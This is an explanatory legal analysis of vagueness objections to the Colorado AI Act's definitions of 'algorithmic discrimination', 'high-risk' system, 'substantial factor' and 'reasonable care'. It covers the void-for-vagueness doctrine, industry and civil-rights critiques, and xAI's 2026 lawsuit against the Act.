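# Vagueness objections to the Colorado AI Act's definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk" systems

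## What the 2024 law said, and what makes a law too vague

The Colorado AI Act, formally Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was a consumer protection law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, schooling and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) counts it as the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. Industry groups, think tanks and later the AI company xAI objected that its main terms were too vague. They argued that a business could not tell which of its systems the law covered or what it had to prevent, and so could not know when the state might take enforcement action against it. Defenders replied that the Act largely applied existing civil rights law to software.

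The Act never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a lighter replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which starts on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

### The definitions

The reach of the 2024 Act depended on a chain of definitions in the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The first was "consequential decision", which meant a decision with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms. The Act listed eight areas: education, employment, housing, insurance, health care, legal services, lending and other financial services, and essential government services.

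*The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a policy brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the phrase as "material, legal, or similarly significant", which would cover any legal effect. The statute has no comma after "material", so a legal effect had to be material.

The next term, "substantial factor", was the Act's test of how much an AI output had to contribute to a decision. An output had to meet three conditions: it assists in making a consequential decision, it is capable of altering the outcome, and an AI system generated it. The second condition could be met even if the output did not change the outcome. Under a further clause, the term included "any use" of AI to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "concerning a consumer", provided that the output served as a basis for a consequential decision about that person. The output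 had to be only "a" basis for the decision, not the main one.

Suppose an employer has a chatbot summarize cover letters, and a recruiter reads the summaries before choosing whom to interview. A summary assists the choice and could alter the outcome, for instance by leaving out the one qualification the recruiter wanted. Under the law's plain wording, it looks like a substantial factor, even though a person made every choice. The text leaves open whether the "any use" clause only illustrates the three elements or adds cases in which the output could not have changed the result.

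The law defined a "high-risk" AI system as one that, when deployed, makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. The label therefore depended mostly on how a system was used rather than on how powerful or dangerous it was, so the same program could be high-risk at a bank but unregulated at a bakery.

The Act excluded two kinds of systems from the high-risk category based on their intended purpose. The first was systems meant to perform "a narrow procedural task", a phrase the Act did not define. The second was systems meant to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, provided they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review.

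The Act also listed 18 everyday technologies as exclusions from "high-risk" systems, including spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers, databases, firewalls, spam filters, video games, and anti-fraud tools without facial recognition. The list covered chatbots that give information or recommendations if a use policy barred them from generating discriminatory or harmful content. But a listed technology was excluded only if it did not make a consequential decision and was not a substantial factor in one. This condition repeats the definition of "high-risk," so the list excluded nothing that the definition did not already exclude. Rice and colleagues concede that critics might find the list redundant, and suggest that the sponsor probably included it for clarity and to win support from businesses worried about overbreadth.

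The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which covered any use of AI that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" disadvantaging people on a protected ground. The grounds were race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, age, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English, plus any other class that Colorado or federal law protects.

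The word "unlawful" makes the definition much narrower, but readers have to look to other law to learn which differences count. The National Association of Attorneys General, in an explainer on the Act, omits the word and describes the definition as covering any differential treatment or impact. Rice and colleagues think the word may signal that the sponsor wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI, not expand it. They also read "impact" as covering disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls disproportionately on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

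The verb in the definition of algorithmic discrimination changed during drafting. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), written for the Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to a system that "materially increases the risk of" unlawful treatment or impact. The signed Act uses "results in", so the definition covers discrimination that has already happened, and the Act refers to risk in the duty to prevent it.

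The definition excluded a business's use of a high-risk system solely to test itself for discrimination or to ensure that it complied with the law. It also excluded the use of such a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Private clubs not open to the public were exempt.

### The duty of care and its enforcement

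The Act required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination wherever the risk of it was known or "reasonably foreseeable". Developers build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers use high-risk ones. Unlike the deployer's duty, the developer's covered only risks arising from the intended and contracted uses of its system. Rice and colleagues contrast the reasonable-care duty with bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. They think the Colorado wording probably ruled out strict liability, which is liability regardless of how careful one has been, and would have led enforcers to weigh the circumstances and industry standards.

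"Reasonable care" is an open phrase, but the Act made it more definite by giving companies that met the listed requirements a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. Developers mostly had to provide documentation that summarized the training data and described the system's known limitations, how they had evaluated it and what they had done to reduce the risk of discrimination. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and known deployers.

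Deployers had more duties. They needed a risk management program and an impact assessment at least once a year, and they had to tell consumers when a high-risk system was in use. Anyone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these requirements if they met further conditions. The presumption of reasonable care would have given companies a considerable advantage in court, because the attorney general would have had to show that a company had been careless despite meeting the law's requirements.

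The law also gave companies that had violated it an affirmative defense. A company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

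Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and individuals had no right to sue under it. The Act specified no fine but classed violations as unfair trade practices. The National Association of Attorneys General puts the penalty for these under Colorado's general consumer protection statute at up to $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly wrote that the attorney general "may" issue rules, so rulemaking was optional. The Act listed six subjects for rules, including impact assessments and the presumption of reasonable care, but definitions were not among them. The general power to make rules "as necessary" for implementing and enforcing the Act might still have covered definitions.

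### The rule against vague laws

American courts can strike down a law that is too unclear for people to know what it requires. This rule, known as void for vagueness, comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and applies to state laws through the Fourteenth Amendment. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which arose from a protest outside an Illinois high school. The Court gave two main reasons for the rule. First, people should have a reasonable opportunity to know what the law prohibits so they can obey it. Second, without explicit standards, police, judges and juries end up making policy case by case, which invites arbitrary enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the Court has since called arbitrary enforcement the more important concern.

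Richard Grayned, the protester, lost on this point. The city's ordinance banned noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, and the Court said "tends to" might have troubled it had the phrase stood alone. It upheld the ordinance, in what it called a close case, because Illinois courts had read similar words narrowly, disturbance could be measured by its effect on a school's normal activities, and the ordinance reached only willful acts. "Condemned to the use of words, we can never expect mathematical certainty," the Court wrote. It contrasted the ordinance with one it had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the sidewalk for behavior "annoying" to passersby, a standard that depended entirely on who was annoyed.

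In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. Deciding whether a lender took reasonable care might require weeks of expert testimony, but that alone would not make "reasonable care" vague.

An enforcer can also deprive people of fair notice by changing how it reads a law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a broadcasting regulator had tightened its indecency policy in 2004 and then applied the new policy to programs from 2002 and 2003. The regulator fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each over about seven seconds of nudity. The statute had not changed, but the Court held that the broadcasters had no fair notice of the regulator's new reading.

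The Constitution requires more clarity from some kinds of law than from others. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the differences in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop called Flipside sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. The Court said that economic regulation is subject to a looser test, since businesses can be expected to read the rules in advance and can often ask officials what they mean. The Court also tolerates more imprecision when penalties are civil and when a law punishes only knowing or intentional conduct. It applies a stricter test to laws that threaten free speech or other constitutional rights. *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, a law review article by a different Rice, calls these distinctions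 "blunt categorizations".

The 2024 Act regulated businesses and carried civil penalties, so the looser test would probably have applied unless a court found that the Act restricted speech. By its own terms, the Act imposed no obligation that would adversely affect freedom of speech. Economic regulations can still be struck down as vague. The Congressional Research Service lists one example, a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessities, though that was a criminal law.

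*Hoffman Estates* also addresses facial challenges, which attack a whole law rather than one use of it. The Court held that where no constitutionally protected conduct is at stake, such a challenge succeeds only if the law is "impermissibly vague in all of its applications". Flipside's facial challenge failed because it sold roach clips, which the village's guidelines named, so at least one application was clear. The justices accepted that village officials were confused about some items and relied heavily on police judgment. But they noted that later regulations might fix this, and that there could be no evidence of discriminatory enforcement before the law was enforced.

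That demanding rule is now in doubt. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law. The provision lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for conduct presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Some crimes plainly fit those words, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the majority said the Court's holdings "squarely contradict" the idea that a few clear cases save a vague provision. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause, again over dissents. One federal district court has since called the law on facial challenges "limited and unclear", and surmised that, outside free speech cases, they may succeed when the risk of arbitrary enforcement is high.

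It is hard to say how far this helps a business challenging a civil statute. Koh (2019) attributes the result in *Johnson* to the clause's wording combined with the method courts had used to interpret it, so a loosely worded statute without that history is not in the same position. Vagueness rulings are hard to predict in any case. The legal scholar Johnson (2023), who has no connection to the case, argues that the official test "hardly explains the outcomes or rationales" of the Court's vagueness decisions.

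A company can also bring an as-applied challenge, which claims only that the law is too vague in that company's situation. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to controlled substances. A court found the ban vague as applied to a substance chemists disagreed about, but the ban remained in force for other substances.

### Unclear, broad or unwise

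People often call a law vague when they mean something else. A term is unclear when a careful reader cannot tell what it covers. "Narrow procedural task" is arguably unclear, since the 2024 Act neither defined it nor gave examples. A definition, a rule or a court's interpretation can clarify such a term.

A term can also be clear and still cover a great deal. Someone who complains that "any use" of AI to generate content about a consumer would include a recruiter's chatbot summaries understands the words but thinks they cover too much. In a footnote to *Hoffman Estates*, the Court imagined a state court reading the village's ordinance to ban the sale of every kind of pipe. A seller of corncob pipes could then object that the village had never meant to cover them, but could not call the law vague. Breadth becomes a separate constitutional defect, called overbreadth, when a law prohibits protected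 conduct such as speech, and under *Grayned* even a "clear and precise" law can be overbroad. Otherwise, the remedy for a law that covers too much is to narrow the statute.

A term can also be clear but, to a critic, bad policy. Anyone who thinks the state should pursue only intentional discrimination will dislike the word "impact" in the 2024 Act, however it is defined. Such objections belong in the legislature. In *Hoffman Estates*, the justices declined to consider whether drug paraphernalia laws were wise or effective, and said that doubts about their effectiveness were "not a defect of clarity".

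The distinction between unclear and broad laws is less sharp than court opinions suggest. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that a clear law covering a great deal of ordinary conduct also lets prosecutors choose whom to pursue, yet courts treat that discretion as a constitutional problem only when the law is vague. A clear but very broad definition of "high-risk" would likewise have let the attorney general choose which of thousands of employers, lenders and landlords to pursue.

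## Think tank and industry objections, and the replies to them

Vagueness was one complaint among several, and some of the Act's best-known critics barely raised it. Soon after the signing, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the cost of compliance, the overlap with existing law and the prospect of conflicting state rules. Its *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* mentions "open-ended mandates" but comes no closer to calling the law unclear. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from the software trade association SIIA, reports worries about small firms, thin consultation, workability and the state's capacity to oversee the law.

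By the summer of 2025, the R Street Institute was complaining directly about vagueness. Its *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* refers to "ambiguous new standards" and "vague, costly mandates" but gives no example of a business that could not tell whether the law applied to it. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, called the terms "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" "remarkably ambiguous", but he was testifying about a Virginia bill with narrower definitions than Colorado's.

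Boulder Chamber (2025) also objected to "vague definitions". Kyle Shannon, a Denver startup founder writing in The Colorado Sun, recalled warning of widespread uncertainty about whom the law covered. Arsen Kourinian, a lawyer at Mayer Brown quoted in Kiowa County Press' *California v. Colorado*, thought companies objected less to the law's existence than to provisions that were hard to apply to actual uses. These complaints are decent evidence that people were confused. Whether the law's text caused the confusion depends on its wording, and the critics who quoted it mostly quoted four terms.

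### "Algorithmic discrimination"

The libertarian Reason Foundation made the fullest case against this definition. Its *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* argues that most Colorado discrimination cases require proof of intentional conduct, whereas a statistical pattern would have been enough under the Act. Reason thought it unclear, for example, whether an employer using AI would be liable if women lost out on jobs more often than men because of family obligations. An employment-law newsletter, JD Supra's *Colorado Enacted Nation's First Ever (Nightmare) Law Addressing "Algorithmic Discrimination"* (2024), adds that federal job discrimination law does not require employers to run statistical tests for such patterns, while the Act in effect did. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, called the concept "conveniently elastic".

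The reply is that a statistical gap also had to be "unlawful" under some other law to count as algorithmic discrimination. Federal employment law already prohibits some disparate impacts on women and minorities unless the employer can justify the practice that causes them. On this reading, Reason's hypothetical employer would have faced the same test, with the same result, under the Act as under existing law.

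That works less well for grounds such as limited proficiency in English, which few civil rights statutes name. Either the Act itself made unintended effects on such people unlawful, which created a new disparate-impact rule, or listing the ground added little. The narrower reading fits the text better, since the list ends with any "other classification protected" under state or federal law, which implies that the law already protected the ones before it. But companies had no ruling to rely on, and the critics were right that this left a gap.

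Thierer's main argument is hard to reconcile with the charge of vagueness. He told Virginia's legislators that algorithmic discrimination was already "flatly illegal" under civil rights law. If managers know what that law prohibits, they could tell from the word "unlawful" what the Colorado definition covered. A critic can hold both views by saying that existing law is applied to decisions after the fact, while the Act required companies to predict them. But that is an objection to the duty of reasonable care, not to this definition.

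The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024 that the definition of "algorithmic discrimination" and its exceptions matched no existing civil rights law. CDT feared that courts would apply one standard to discrimination by software and another to discrimination by people. It wanted the Colorado Civil Rights Division to have the power to interpret the terms.

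Legislators did fix one problem, the early draft's phrase "materially increases the risk of". A commenter with some legal training gave the committee the example of software that accurately explains what the Americans with Disabilities Act requires for a particular applicant. The software helps the employer comply, but it also shows what compliance will cost, which might discourage the hire. Under that wording, accurate legal advice could therefore count as algorithmic discrimination.

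The phrase remained in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), which the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, offered at second reading. Combined with the duty of care, it would have required companies to guard against foreseeable risks of an increased risk. The final wording, "results in," removed the repeated reference to risk. It also resolved the commenter's case, unless the employer went on to reject the applicant unlawfully.

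In December 2024, the software trade association BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, marked up the Colorado General Assembly's text with proposed changes. BSA rewrote several definitions but offered no new wording for "algorithmic discrimination". It also proposed putting "materially increases" back into the law, in the test for when a change to a high-risk system makes a company its developer. BSA's members evidently thought they could work with that phrase, whatever their objections to the Act.

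### "Consequential decision"

JD Supra's newsletter quoted the phrase "material legal or similarly significant effect" and added, "who knows what that phrase means?" Colorado companies had already encountered similar wording in the state's privacy law, which gave a right to opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". The Act's notice provisions referred to that right. The Act's list of eight areas narrowed the phrase further. Deciding whether a marginal effect, such as a small change in a loan's late fee, was "material" still required judgment.

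Industry's main request was for a narrower scope. BSA (2024) asked the committee to limit the term to decisions about a person's eligibility that result in "the provision or denial of" a job, loan or home. The bill then covered "access to, or the availability, cost, or terms of" these things. BSA said it wanted to avoid "overbroad application", and it praised much of the rest of the bill.

BSA got about half of what it asked for. The floor amendment and the signed Act refer to "provision or denial", but both also cover cost and terms. Under BSA's wording, a lender's software could have approved every applicant and charged one ethnic group more without making a consequential decision. "Cost or terms" is clear, so the dispute was over policy rather than vagueness. BSA tried again in December 2024, proposing that the definition refer to an effect on "a consumer's eligibility".

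Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, raised a harder case in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, a February 2025 piece in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In his example, an employer pays to promote a job listing on social media, and the platform's algorithms show it mainly to white and Asian men. Ball asked whether the employer would need a risk management plan and an impact assessment to use the platform's advertising system.

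The Act left open whether someone who never sees a job advertisement has been denied "an employment opportunity". A rule limited to eligibility would have settled the question in the employer's favor, because not seeing an advertisement doesn't affect a person's eligibility. The narrower wording would have been clearer in this case, but it would have left a familiar kind of exclusion outside the law.

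### "Substantial factor"

Reason wrongly claimed that the text gave "no guidance" on how much AI had to assist in a decision before the law applied. Reason quoted the definition of "consequential decision" as though it were the test for a high-risk system, and never mentioned "substantial factor", which legislators had defined for this purpose. Under that definition, the AI's contribution must be "capable of altering the outcome", which is a very low threshold.

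Virginia's bill set a higher threshold for AI's role in a decision. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), AI had to be the "principal basis" for a decision under the Virginia bill, but only "a basis" in Colorado. Virginia's test covers less but is harder to apply, since a company must weigh the software's output against everything else the decision-maker considered. Colorado's lower threshold spared companies most, but not all, of that weighing. A recruiter may have a score available on screen and almost never open it, and the Act did not explain how remote a system's capability to alter the outcome could be and still count.

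The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), another trade group, predicted that "substantial factor" would confuse the market. Ball, writing about bills in a dozen states with varying definitions, asked whether using ChatGPT to filter résumés would be a substantial factor, and answered "Maybe!" Under Colorado's definition, the answer was almost certainly yes, since a filter determines which applicants the employer considers.

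Reason's own example is closer. An employer uses AI to filter out incomplete job applications, which Reason thought "may trigger liability". The employer would have to work through the Act in steps:

1. Is it an AI system? The Act covered machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. A web form that refuses a blank field probably infers nothing, although the commenter who raised the disability example thought the definition loose enough to cover a toaster.
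2. Is there a consequential decision? If the software rejects the application for good, it has denied someone an employment opportunity. If it sends the form back with a request for the missing page, it probably has not.
3. Does the software make the decision, or is it a substantial factor in it? A filter that rejects applications automatically makes the decision. One that flags them for a recruiter is capable of altering the outcome.
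4. Does an exclusion apply? The Act excluded systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", and checking that every section of a form is complete looks like one.

The exclusion, unlike the list of everyday technologies, applied even to systems that made consequential decisions. A simple completeness check was therefore probably outside the law even if it turned people away.

Software may not be performing a "narrow procedural task" when it judges quality, for example by treating a two-line answer or a résumé with a three-year gap as incomplete. Few people would call that assessment of the applicant procedural. Ball points out that the phrase also appears in the European Union's AI Act, which has a separate exemption for tasks that prepare for an assessment. Virginia's legislators copied both exemptions, but Colorado's omitted the one for preparatory tasks, which makes it harder to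 argue that sorting applications for a human reviewer was merely procedural.

An employer would not have been liable for discrimination merely because its filter counted as high-risk. The Act's duties would have applied, and the employer would have had to consider, for instance, whether applicants with limited English were leaving more boxes blank. The term Reason criticized does have an unclear boundary, but its example falls outside the high-risk category.

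CDT made the opposite objection to the same term, that it covered too little. The bill before the committee covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one. CDT argued that vendors almost always describe their products as tools to assist humans, and that employers always say a human makes the final choice. A vendor could avoid the law by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and an employer could do so by having someone rubber-stamp the results. A company that considered itself exempt would not have to disclose that it used AI, so the people affected would not know enough to challenge it.

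CDT cited New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits and disclosures for some automated hiring tools. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found that few companies were conducting the audits or making the disclosures. Like the Colorado bill, the city's law applied only to tools with a large enough role in the decision, and Ball agrees that even cursory human review let employers avoid it. The finding is consistent with CDT's theory but doesn't prove it, because a company that publishes no audit may have exempted itself, but it may also be breaking the law or not using such software.

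CDT asked for a definition that covered any use of AI that could alter the outcome. Rodriguez's floor amendment included a very similar definition, which became law. Much of the breadth that critics later objected to therefore closed a loophole.

In December 2024, BSA proposed defining a "high-risk" system as one "specifically designed" or modified to make a consequential decision, which would have made the vendor's stated purpose decisive again. It also proposed replacing "is capable of altering" with "alters". Companies would have found that wording harder to apply in advance, even though it sounds more exact, because they would need to know what their recruiters would have done without the software.

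Virginia's experience suggests that a narrower test would not have ended the argument. Thierer called the state's bill ambiguous. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* that the bill's exceptions let companies decide whether to comply.

### "Reasonable care"

CTA called this standard "vague and ambiguous" because the technology changes so fast. Precautions that are reasonable today may not be later, and a company has to choose them now. R Street argued that bias is inherent in models trained on huge datasets and that attempts to train it away can skew the results in another direction. If nobody can remove bias altogether, a company needs to know how much effort the standard requires.

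American courts have asked the same question for generations in negligence cases. They judge drivers, doctors and manufacturers by what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position, without listing every precaution beforehand. Medicine changes too, and doctors still have to meet the standard of the day. The employment law firm Littler made the connection to tort law itself when its *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* described the bill as creating "statutory tort liability", meaning liability for a civil wrong defined by statute.

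The comparison is imperfect because doctors can consult a large body of past cases and professional custom, whereas the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) describes Colorado's general duty of care for AI as new. Negligence law developed mostly through private lawsuits, which the Act did not allow. BSA praised the decision to leave enforcement to the attorney general alone, saying this would make enforcement consistent, but it would also have given courts fewer chances to explain what care required.

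The presumption of reasonable care made up for some of this vagueness, because the requirements for earning it were more specific and gave compliance officers a good deal of practical guidance. A deployer's risk management program had to be reasonable given the company's size and complexity, the kind of systems it used, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. The program could follow published standards, including one from the International Organization for Standardization.

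Reason objected that in an enforcement action the burden of proof fell on the company, reversing the normal order. This is partly right, because a company would have had to show that it qualified for the presumption, but the burden would then have returned to the attorney general.

JD Supra's newsletter raised a stronger objection. To earn the presumption, companies also had to meet any further requirements that the attorney general set by rule, and until those rules existed, nobody could be sure what the requirements would be. The newsletter considered this clause too vague to enforce and probably a breach of the separation of powers.

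### The supporters' own complaints

Supporters of the law also wanted changes to it. After the 2025 delay, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the Act "a solid foundation" and opposed any weakening or further delay. It valued the notices to affected people, their right to correct wrong data and appeal decisions, and the annual impact assessments, which required companies to look for problems before anyone complained.

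EFF mainly criticized the bill's weak enforcement. It wanted individuals to be able to sue, arguing that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation and that industries sometimes capture their regulators. As an example, it said that people in Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights, but those in Illinois benefit far more from them because they can go to court. CDT also wanted individuals to be able to sue, describing the officials who would enforce the bill as understaffed.

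EFF most wanted to remove the presumption of reasonable care, which gave companies some certainty. It called the presumption "confusing" and feared that it would make discrimination claims harder for individuals to prove. The Act's text gives that fear limited support, because the presumption applied only in actions brought by the attorney general. It would have become a more serious obstacle if legislators had let individuals sue under the Act, as EFF also wanted, but kept the presumption. CDT described the bill's presumptions and defenses as "vague in their outer bounds". Both sides found the law unclear, usually in provisions that favored the other side.

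Some supporters doubted that industry's aim was clarity. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the delay to intensive lobbying and says the delay gave companies another session to seek a weaker law or a repeal. CDT had told the committee that key parts of the original bill followed model legislation from Workday, the human resources software company, "almost verbatim". It added that the working group behind the Connecticut bill on which Colorado's drew had four industry representatives and none from labor or civil rights groups. If CDT was right, some of the law's language had come from a company that would have had to comply with it, though industry drafts can be unclear too and the bill changed considerably before it passed.

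## The claim that the law was unconstitutionally vague

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in the federal district court in Colorado on April 9, 2026, less than twelve weeks before the 2024 Act was due to take effect. One of the six counts in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is that the Act was too vague. The others are that it burdened speech, compelled speech through its disclosure rules, regulated conduct outside Colorado, burdened interstate commerce too heavily, and denied equal protection by favoring efforts to increase diversity.

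The vagueness claim is Count V of xAI's complaint. It fills about three of the 75 pages and consists largely of questions. xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued as a developer, so the deployers' duties were not at issue.

Colorado has not answered the complaint, so no one has yet argued the state's side in court. In reply, the state could draw on the Supreme Court's vagueness cases, the Act's wording and, on some points, a ruling against xAI in California.

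### "Algorithmic discrimination" and its exception

The definition covered discrimination on the basis of an "actual or perceived" trait. xAI asks whose perception counts, that of the person who suffers the discrimination or that of the AI system. In form this is a proper vagueness question, because under *Williams* a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the state must prove. But when an employer rejects a man because it wrongly takes him for a Muslim, the ordinary answer is that the employer's belief counts. Federal disability law has long protected people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled.

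Software makes the question harder because a model may give lower scores to people with certain first names or zip codes without anything one could call a perception of race. In many such cases the state could have relied on the word "impact", which does not depend on perception.

xAI also asks how "treatment" differs from "impact", and how the Act's tests differ from the traditional ones. The usual answer is that treatment is deliberate and impact need not be, and that "unlawful" refers the reader to the existing tests. xAI gives much the same answer in its first count, where it argues that the wording "makes clear" that the Act reached statistical imbalances as well as intentional discrimination. Elsewhere it cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a disparate-impact suit over AI hiring software under existing federal law. Plaintiffs may argue inconsistent theories, but a judge deciding whether businesses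 could understand the phrase would probably notice that this one had.

xAI raises better questions about the exception for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers. It asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, whether it includes 19th-century discrimination against the Irish and Italians, and which traits count toward "diversity". Neither term refers to another body of law the way "unlawful" does. An official would have had little guidance in deciding whether a recruitment drive aimed at Irish Americans qualified for the exception.

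The harm is limited, though, because the phrases appear only in an exception. Only a company using AI solely to widen a pool needed to know what they meant, and xAI does not claim to have been such a company.

### "Substantial factor"

Count V calls the definition of "substantial factor" "so amorphous it encompasses virtually all uses of AI systems". "Amorphous" is a charge of vagueness, but the rest of the quotation is a charge of breadth. The two charges are in tension, because if the definition covers virtually every use, a company can be fairly sure that it covers its own.

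xAI's evidence is all about breadth. Count V quotes the clause on "any use" of AI and leaves out the three conditions before it. In the first count, xAI says flatly that the Act would reach an employer who has Grok write interview questions. It says the same of judges who use AI to compile a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades.

Both examples are less certain than xAI suggests. The "any use" clause applied to content "concerning a consumer". A standard list of interview questions doesn't concern a consumer, though questions based on one applicant's résumé might. Compiling a spreadsheet seems to fall under the exclusion for "a narrow procedural task", which xAI doesn't mention. The definition was therefore unclear in some cases, but xAI was arguing that it had almost no limits. Excessive breadth matters more to xAI's speech claims, where the state may have to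 show that a law restricts no more speech than necessary.

xAI also states without qualification that Grok "is" a high-risk system. To bring the case it had to show only that the Act "arguably" covered its conduct, so it could have expressed doubt. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague for others. *Johnson v. United States* has weakened the related rule on facial challenges, but a court would still want to know what xAI itself had been unable to work out.

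xAI's consumer terms of service, which it quotes in the complaint, forbid "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical matters. The list is close to the Act's own, and xAI expects ordinary customers to follow it. That helps the state defend the term "consequential decision", though it does little to clarify how large a part AI must play in one.

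### "Reasonable care"

xAI dismisses "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" in a single sentence as "undefined and uncertain". A missing definition is not enough to make a law void, least of all when the words are familiar from negligence law. The majority in *Johnson* said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. The trouble in *Johnson* was that judges had to assess the risk of an imagined, typical version of a crime. In Colorado they would have looked at what a particular company did with a particular system. Count V also leaves out the presumption of reasonable care.

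xAI makes a stronger argument in other counts. It cites surveys that catalog dozens of ways to measure fairness, with no consensus on which to use, and says that rebalancing a model has no "logical end point". The duty of care works in ordinary negligence partly because people in a trade know roughly what others in it do. A developer has less guidance if experts disagree about what an unbiased model would look like.

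Colorado could reply that the Act required care, not a bias-free model. A developer could test its system by several measures, record the results and explain its choices. Disagreement among experts might help the developer in court, since it is hard to call a choice careless when much of the field would have made it too. This argument would have reassured a large company with lawyers more than a small one.

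### The disclosure terms and the California ruling

Either the developer's own testing or a "credible report" that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination could trigger the developer's 90-day notice. xAI asks whether one consumer's report would be enough and, if not, how many it would take. The Act partly resolved this by requiring the report to come from a deployer. Developers still had to judge whether a report was "credible" and when discrimination was "reasonably likely" to have occurred, but businesses make that kind of judgment whenever a customer reports a defect.

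Developers also had to give deployers "high-level summaries" of the type of data used in training. xAI asks how high-level these had to be. It had already raised a very similar question in a December 2025 lawsuit against California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. xAI argued that the law took trade secrets without compensation, compelled speech and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

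Bernal ruled on vagueness, but only provisionally. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the reasoning at length. Bernal conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" might not be "the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that a precise list of required information followed it. When xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, Bernal answered that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors.

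xAI had also complained that the law left "dataset" undefined, and Bernal observed that the company used the word "with ease" throughout its own complaint. When xAI asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other developers, the judge replied that it had not claimed to have any. xAI had brought an as-applied challenge, so it had to face the problem itself. Bernal left some questions open, among them whether "training" data differs from "development" data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

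Five weeks later, xAI filed a vagueness count in Colorado that consisted mostly of hypotheticals. The same criticism applies to much of it, particularly the questions about Irish history and consumer reports. Bernal's reasoning on "high-level summary" is less useful to Colorado, because the Colorado phrase was not followed by a list of twelve topics. But Colorado required less, only a summary of the "type" of data, and dealt with data governance and bias testing in separate provisions.

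xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It filed its opening brief on May 15, 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's own brief of July 22, which argued that the public needs more information about generative AI systems. xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

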